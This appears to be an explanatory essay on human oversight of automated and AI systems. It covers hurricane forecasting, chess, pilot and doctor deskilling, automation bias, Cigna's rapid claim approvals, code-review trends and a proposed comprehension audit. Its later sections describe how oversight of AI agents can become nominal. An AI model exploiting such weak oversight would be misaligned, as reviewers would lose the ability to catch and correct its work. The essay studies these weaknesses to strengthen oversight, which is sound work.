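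AI weather models can also fail in ways a forecaster has to know about. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted the paths of hurricanes very well but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who knew this could use the predicted path and ignore the wind speeds. But such knowledge is soon built into the software. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, though it does not yet apply to the set of 51 forecasts.

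DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead in 2026, making it harder to argue that the model only looked best because it had been selected in hindsight. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. The first Atlantic hurricane of the season, Isaias, came in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially sent it towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the main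 physics-based systems predicted it a day or more too late.

The forecasters could see DeepMind's output but did not simply copy it, partly because they wanted to avoid sudden changes. Two days before Isaias made landfall, they moved the official track east but left it west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). In September, DeepMind had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, but its predicted track shifted from one forecast to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center who compiled the comparison, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

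The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. That is a good reason to adjust a forecast, but a weak reason to think only a person can do it, since software can also smooth a series of forecasts. Judging whether a sudden shift is the start of a trend is harder, and people may not always be better at it.

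### Advising the public and carrying responsibility

Novak and colleagues distinguish a forecast's "quality", or how closely it matches the weather, from its "value", or the benefit people get from using it. The subtraction above measures only quality. A forecaster might leave every number unchanged and still add value by helping a mayor understand that a 30% chance of flooding is enough to justify closing a hospital's ground floor.

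Weather services increasingly want this second kind of help. In *The evolving role of humans in weather prediction and communication* (2022), Stuart, Hartfield and Schultz describe forecasters who selectively edit databases that models have already filled in, and ask whether that is still "forecasting". They argue that meteorologists now need more training in probability, communication and supporting other people's decisions, and that the US government and universities should change their requirements to match.

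Forecasters also test the tools. In a February 2026 National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett, the hurricane center's science officer, said the center and its partners checked AI models thoroughly before forecasters began using them as guidance for operational decisions. This is oversight of the model as a whole, and a forecaster can be good at it even if she rarely improves an individual forecast.

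Forecasters also take responsibility, since somebody has to issue a hurricane warning and answer for it afterwards. The hurricane center answers to the government for its accuracy too. In 2025 its target for two-day Atlantic track errors was 52 nautical miles, and it narrowly missed with 53.4. But holding a forecaster responsible does not give her the ability to improve the forecast. If she can no longer tell when the model is wrong, her oversight is nominal, even though she is still publicly accountable for the warning.

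### Chess players and their engines

Computer scientists and engineers, rather than chess players, wrote most chess programs, known as engines, though a few of them were also strong players. Hans Berliner, for example, won the world championship in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, and later built chess computers.

For some years after engines could beat the best players, a person working with an engine could still play better than an engine alone. The best-known example is a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess. His conclusion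 was reasonable for that one tournament, but the engines of 2005 were far weaker than today's.

Correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines, offers more recent evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) explains how he used to win by finding ideas that the engines missed. In one game, the engines' top line won a pawn, but he saw that his opponent could then block the position and draw. He chose another move and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move that at first seemed to lose a piece. He had found it before the game and confirmed it with a computer.

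Edwards thinks neural-network engines have nearly ended this. Berliner won his championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd championship, which finished in 2022, with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In another game in that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a particular pawn. The rest of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried a different plan. The game still ended in a draw.

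Draws now dominate correspondence chess. In the discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one participant noted that, apart from the player who came last, nobody in the final had won or lost more than two games. Another recalled a recent lower-level tournament in which 54 of 55 games were drawn. For the next world championship final, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 draws by late November 2023 and joked that 17 copies of the same engine were playing. This was an early count, since 17 players who each meet once play 136 games. Another commenter would not have been surprised if the event's only win came from somebody copying a move incorrectly, which would make a mistake the only visible human contribution.

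Draws alone do not prove that people add nothing. Both players in these games have engines, so the players' contributions may cancel out, and if perfect play leads to a draw, even a helpful person cannot improve on that result. A better test would be many games between a person using an engine and the same engine alone. The games could start from unbalanced positions, which the organisers of a leading engine championship already use to avoid endless draws, according to The Spectator. Until someone runs such a test, Edwards's experience suggests only that a strong player now adds very little.

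### When the expert stays anyway

Professional chess survived because people enjoy watching other people play. Ordinary tournaments forbid engines during games, so players can earn a living without adding anything to an engine's play.

A weather forecaster's position is more mixed. She may stay because she recognises a dangerous storm that the models underestimate, which is added value in the strict sense. She may also stay because a mayor trusts her explanation, or because the government wants a person to issue the warning. The last two are good reasons to employ her, but they would hold even if she never caught another error. A weather service that kept forecasters only as advisers could stop giving them time to question the models, and its average scores might not change until an unusual storm arrived.

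## Loss of skill when the machine does the work

A forecaster who is needed mainly for unusual storms must stay good at forecasting even though software makes nearly all of the ordinary forecasts between them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem more than forty years ago in a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

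Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator.

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill. The operator has to control the process by hand and work out what has gone wrong.
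3. People keep these abilities only by using them. Physical skills deteriorate, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. The automatic system now does the routine work that used to provide this practice.
5. When the operator does take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than she would on a normal day.

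The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

Watching a machine do the work does not keep a person in practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay alert for rare events for no more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

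The argument is strongest for work that cannot stop, such as flying an aircraft. Bainbridge accepts that if a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically, and then nobody has to take over in a hurry.

### Lost skills, missing skills and out-of-date knowledge

An operator may be unready to take over because she has lost a skill through disuse, which is called skill atrophy, or because the machine was already doing the work when she arrived and she never had the skill. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

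An operator may also be as skilled as ever but not know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Some AI researchers now report a similar loss of touch with their own code.

Practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs training from the beginning. An expert who still has the skill but is out of date may need only half an hour and a good briefing, if the emergency leaves that much time.

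### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off.

Most of the pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though they were a little rusty. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

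Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When an altimeter began giving false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until an alarm warned that the aircraft was about to stall, meaning that its wings would no longer hold it up. Eight of them set off the alarm at least four times.

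Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that gives more direct evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. Bainbridge's third step therefore seems right about thinking skills but too pessimistic about well-learned physical ones.

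Attention may matter as much as practice. During the simulator sessions, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20% of the time when using autopilot and 7% of the time when flying fully by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This correlation, from only 16 pilots, does not establish which caused which, but pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates may be getting some of the practice they need.

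### Air France 447

A failure of the airspeed readings led to the crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

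The BEA's findings on the accident, which people often cite as a case of skill atrophy, point at least as much to a skill the pilots never had. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The BEA also described confusing cockpit signals and a breakdown in cooperation between the pilots, so better flying skills alone might not have saved the aircraft.

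### Doctors

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) appeared to find that doctors lost skill within months of starting to use AI. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the colon with a camera, to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and it was on for some days and off for others.

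Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after this change. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result.

This is a surprisingly large fall for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and lost skill may not be the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way. It adds that a before-and-after comparison without randomisation cannot rule out changes in the patients or the season. Midway through the study, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.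 The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Yet the same system had raised detection by about a fifth in a previous randomised trial. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI's help, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

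A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. The researchers tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the trends can be compared with the Polish figures.

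| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations, the less experienced doctors no longer showed a gain after they stopped using AI. The experienced doctors may still have lost a moderate amount of skill, because the data are compatible with a drop of up to a quarter in their odds of finding a polyp.

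Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. It would then be a lapse of attention, as when Snellman's forecasters put in less effort. But a machine usually fails while people are still relying on it, so the Polish situation is more relevant to oversight. The evidence there is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held up while AI was in use, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

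### Programmers

The best experiment on programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), is about learning. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available marks (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This makes sense, because the typical participant without AI encountered three errors and had to fix them, compared with only one for the typical participant with AI.

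More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. So experienced people can also fail to acquire a skill, and they constantly have new skills to learn in a field whose tools change every year.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it and scored 39% on average. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They scored 65% and took only two and a half minutes longer. Two others let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, perhaps the more curious programmers would have done better anyway.

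The session lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave less for the person to do. This seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

### Which skills oversight requires

Some skills, such as reading machine code, are not worth maintaining for most people in a field. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can look up the exact wording of a command. None of Casner's pilots practised navigating by radio beacon, which might not matter if the flight computer and its backups are reliable enough.

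People can reasonably lose a skill if they would still catch serious errors and correct them in time without it. A field could test this by planting errors in realistic work and giving the work to people with and without the skill. If both groups catch and correct the same errors, most people can safely lose the skill. The planted errors must include failures of the tool that replaced the skill, because otherwise the tool will always make the skill look unnecessary.

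The test can separate skills that look like one skill. Almost all of Casner's pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. Their serious errors came from failing to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. A pilot needs that ability with any navigation equipment, so it passes the test even if beacons disappear. When the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to check the answer with a rough calculation, so they need to be able to estimate but don't need the computer's precision.

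Finding errors is the clearest example of a skill programmers need for oversight, and it is where Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind. Shen and Tamkin also list reading code and understanding the ideas behind a library. Both are probably necessary when a person is the last check on a program, but less so when tests or proofs would catch the same mistakes.

### The supply of future experts

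A field can lose a skill even if none of its members do, because experts retire and newcomers may not replace them. Suppose careers last thirty years, experts are spread evenly across career stages, and a field stops training new ones today. After ten years it still has two-thirds of its experts and its work may look as good as ever, but after thirty years it has no experts left.

Newcomers usually learn by doing routine work and having someone more experienced correct their mistakes. This routine work is often the easiest to automate. An employer who automates it saves money immediately, but much of the harm comes years later, to whoever would have hired those newcomers as experts.

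*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, found that newer cohorts practise in a different style from earlier ones. The shift is consistent with practising with AI, but the study's tests do not establish that AI caused it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this comparison alone is not strong evidence that AI help harms skill.

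Randomised trials have found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which those given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test and kept most of that gain a week later. The gains were mostly among those who had asked for explanations. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

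So AI can either train experts or replace their training, and which one happens seems to depend on whether the learner still does the thinking. A junior employee with a deadline has a strong reason to ask the AI for the solution instead of working it out. Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, so they are weak evidence about people who need years to become experts.

### What might preserve the skills

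Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that idea was "laughable". Aviation uses both. American rules also limit how long a pilot can go without flying. Casner and colleagues note that the limit is almost two years for flying alone in good visibility but six months for flying on instruments, because the thinking skills fade faster. Of their 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise, but they usually kept the flight director on, which works out which control movements to make. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough practice.

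In the same study, seven pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. That may work better, but the pilot study did not test it.

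Licensing rules require airline pilots to return to the simulator for regular checks, and American nuclear reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Such tests can reveal that somebody has lost a skill, and they give people a reason to keep practising. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a comprehension audit for AI research, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on that research stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear examiners have an easier task, because the principles behind a reactor are well understood.

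Mitchell and colleagues propose a much longer list of remedies for people who supervise AI agents. Some would keep the overseer thinking, for example by making her record her own judgment before she sees the agent's. Others would preserve her skills through regular work without AI, or protect her attention with breaks and rotation between tasks. If she misses errors that her employer has planted, she would get a rest or retraining. Most of these ideas come from earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues add the idea of tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, because one who no longer asks questions is probably not reviewing the work.

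They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions over many steps that the user has to follow and authorise. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it does not establish their stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which the colonoscopy studies support only weakly. They have not tested their remedies as a package, and they concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

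The remedy with the best experimental support is to change how learners use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and a structured way of questioning it. On a later test without AI, the structured group beat the slides-only group by 0.86 standard deviations, while the group with an unguided assistant did hardly any better than the slides-only group. The trial is good evidence about short-term learning, but it did not test whether people keep a skill over twenty years.

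Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, a quarter to a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings in the second. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. An employer who wants staff to work unaided for part of the week may also need to check, and will have to accept slower work during those hours.

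## Approval without understanding

An expert who has kept all her skills can still end up with only nominal oversight, approving work that she does not understand or cannot stop. An organisation can slide into this without changing any rules, because the approval step remains and somebody still completes it.

### Automation bias

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A person with this bias may act on bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

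*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had only simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

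| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which radiologists would catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misrated more than half of the mammograms.

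These figures probably overstate the harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no suggestion, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and the right ones may have helped the radiologists. The error rate was also unusually high. Radiologists would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, but they would have less reason to doubt any particular suggestion from a more reliable one.

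A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable only 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but expertise may sometimes protect people completely. Perhaps experts can see exactly what to check when the AI marks a spot on a scan, but not when it gives an overall rating.

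Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate it. They concluded the same about complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works. They attributed both to how people divide their attention, and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. If they are right, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much, but giving them fewer things to do at once might.

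### Rare errors and short reviews

A reviewer also has less reason to pay attention as the agent improves. Suppose she spends ten minutes checking each AI-written change, and one change in 200 has a serious fault. Even if she never misses one, she finds a fault only once in about 33 hours of checking. If the agent improves until one change in 2,000 is faulty, she finds one in about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. Almost any other work will seem more useful to her. Her employer might still want her to check, since one fault could ruin a training run that costs far more than two months of her salary.

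Approving an agent's work properly also takes a lot of concentration. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the approver has to track the agent's goals, plan and past actions while judging each decision as an expert and looking out for side effects. Current interfaces do little to help. Chan and colleagues add that faster AI progress could put researchers under time pressure and make them careless.

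Even a diligent reviewer can check the wrong thing. The researcher whose scoring script discarded long answers could have rerun it ten times and got the same wrong result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a hidden defect, they had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it or, sometimes, had misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks. An employer therefore cannot measure oversight by how busy or confident the reviewers are.

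### Cigna's doctors

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were approving claim denials in bulk. Cigna's PxDx system marks a claim for denial if the test or treatment is not on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signs off. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

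At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. If the doctors had spent ten minutes on each, they would have needed 50,000 hours, or about 145 people working full time for two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told the reporters that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Outsiders can often do the same arithmetic for other organisations without knowing what the reviewers were thinking.

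Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer overruled it. The company had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna later said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. It also said the system only matches codes, without AI, and does not stop anyone getting care because the review happens after treatment. These points make each mistake less serious, but Cigna did not give a different figure for the time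 its doctors spent.

A better defence of such a system is that if doctors use their judgment when they draw up the list, perhaps nobody needs to repeat it for every claim. The doctors would then be on the loop, setting limits in advance. But the company should say so, rather than send patients a letter with a doctor's signature.

Some of Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with that wording. At that early stage, the judge largely had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. The judge also dismissed parts of the case, partly because Cigna had shown that its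 PxDx algorithm did not handle three of the patients' claims. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the trial was due in November 2027.

### Pressure to approve

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe box-ticking as "a rational response to an environment that penalizes friction and rewards speed", and better software for reviewers will not change that environment.

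A reviewer may also understand the work and have time to check it, but lack the power to refuse it. If reviewers gave thousands of approvals and no refusals, then either the work was nearly flawless, the reviewers did not feel able to refuse, or they did not check the work.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can happen to such a reviewer when something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a system they could not really control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, whose pilots took much of the blame although the co-pilots had no training for that emergency.

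*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. Green argues from the research that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the policies assume they can. He argues that the requirement also does harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review.

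The weak point in this argument is that the research may not apply to other fields. A judge can do little to check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, while a programmer can test code by running it. Green's remedy works either way, because a field with effective oversight should be able to show that its oversight is effective.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet apply, is a rule of the kind Green criticises. It will require companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but this awareness may not help much if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training does not remove the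 bias.

Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not specify how much the overseers must understand. It also sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a company could follow the article and still get reviews like Cigna's. An AI company's internal research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Holding people responsible can improve oversight if they have real control. Mosier and colleagues (1996) gave students and commercial pilots simulated flight tasks with automated aids. The participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that an employer can produce the effect by declaring someone responsible.

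### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of weaker review in AI research itself. AI companies do not publish their internal code reviews, so they studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

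The researchers counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a trace such as a coding agent's signature. They put 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes in a separate group, whether or not those accounts used AI. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

| Changes | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
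|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

So people still reviewed most changes from ordinary accounts, and the rate for changes without detected AI use hardly moved. The lower rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few projects that accept many AI-assisted changes may account for the gap. Among projects active throughout the study, the rate for high-volume accounts also fell much less, to 44%.

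The fall in comments per line of code is harder to dismiss, because it appears in every group. But most of it comes from reviewers facing more code at once. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted almost tripled.

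Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say, and cleaner code should attract fewer comments. Automated reviewers may already have pointed out the routine mistakes. The line counts include software-generated files, which people seldom read anyway. The study also found traces of AI in only 17% of changes by the end, and since many tools leave no trace, the group without detected AI use must contain some AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a fall in the numbers nor a steady level proves how much people understand, and they argue that finding out requires asking them.

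### The comprehension audit

The comprehension audit is a proposed oral examination in which an independent auditor checks whether people understand the work they approved. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The auditor examines the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if AI agents did nearly all of it.

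The auditors study the code and records in advance, then call a meeting at short notice so that contributors don't have time to learn the material beforehand. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

Team members need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They need only good familiarity with the results and their analysis. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can. The team passes if at least one member can answer on each important point.

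Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a tool that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team's leader says the tool excludes it, but the tool actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one ever has. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change and all the usual quality measures looked healthy.

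After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. The results must not count against individuals in performance reviews, which should give people less reason to bluff.

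### How many audits would be enough

No company could audit everything, so Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one failure is therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

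If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that at least one of 17 audited contributions fails is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99.2%. With 16 audits, the chance is just under 99%.

The same 17 audits are much less likely to catch a failure when failures are rarer. The chance of catching at least one is 83% if a tenth of contributions would fail, and 58% if a twentieth would. Reaching 99% would take 44 audits in the first case and 90 in the second. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also audit contributions that look risky, for example because a team's output has tripled while its review comments have declined.

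The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25% appears to be 12.5%, and the chance that 17 audits catch at least one failure drops to about 90%. Even if auditors recognise every failure they see, 17 random audits would find only about four in a company with 400 contributions a quarter, 100 of which would fail. That can warn the company of a widespread problem, but it would have to audit many more contributions to find the other 96 failures.

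### A minimum level of understanding

The audit builds on the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding that Lin and colleagues argue every overseer needs. A person above the threshold can find errors in plausible-looking output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. The person doesn't need to be able to do the whole job by hand.

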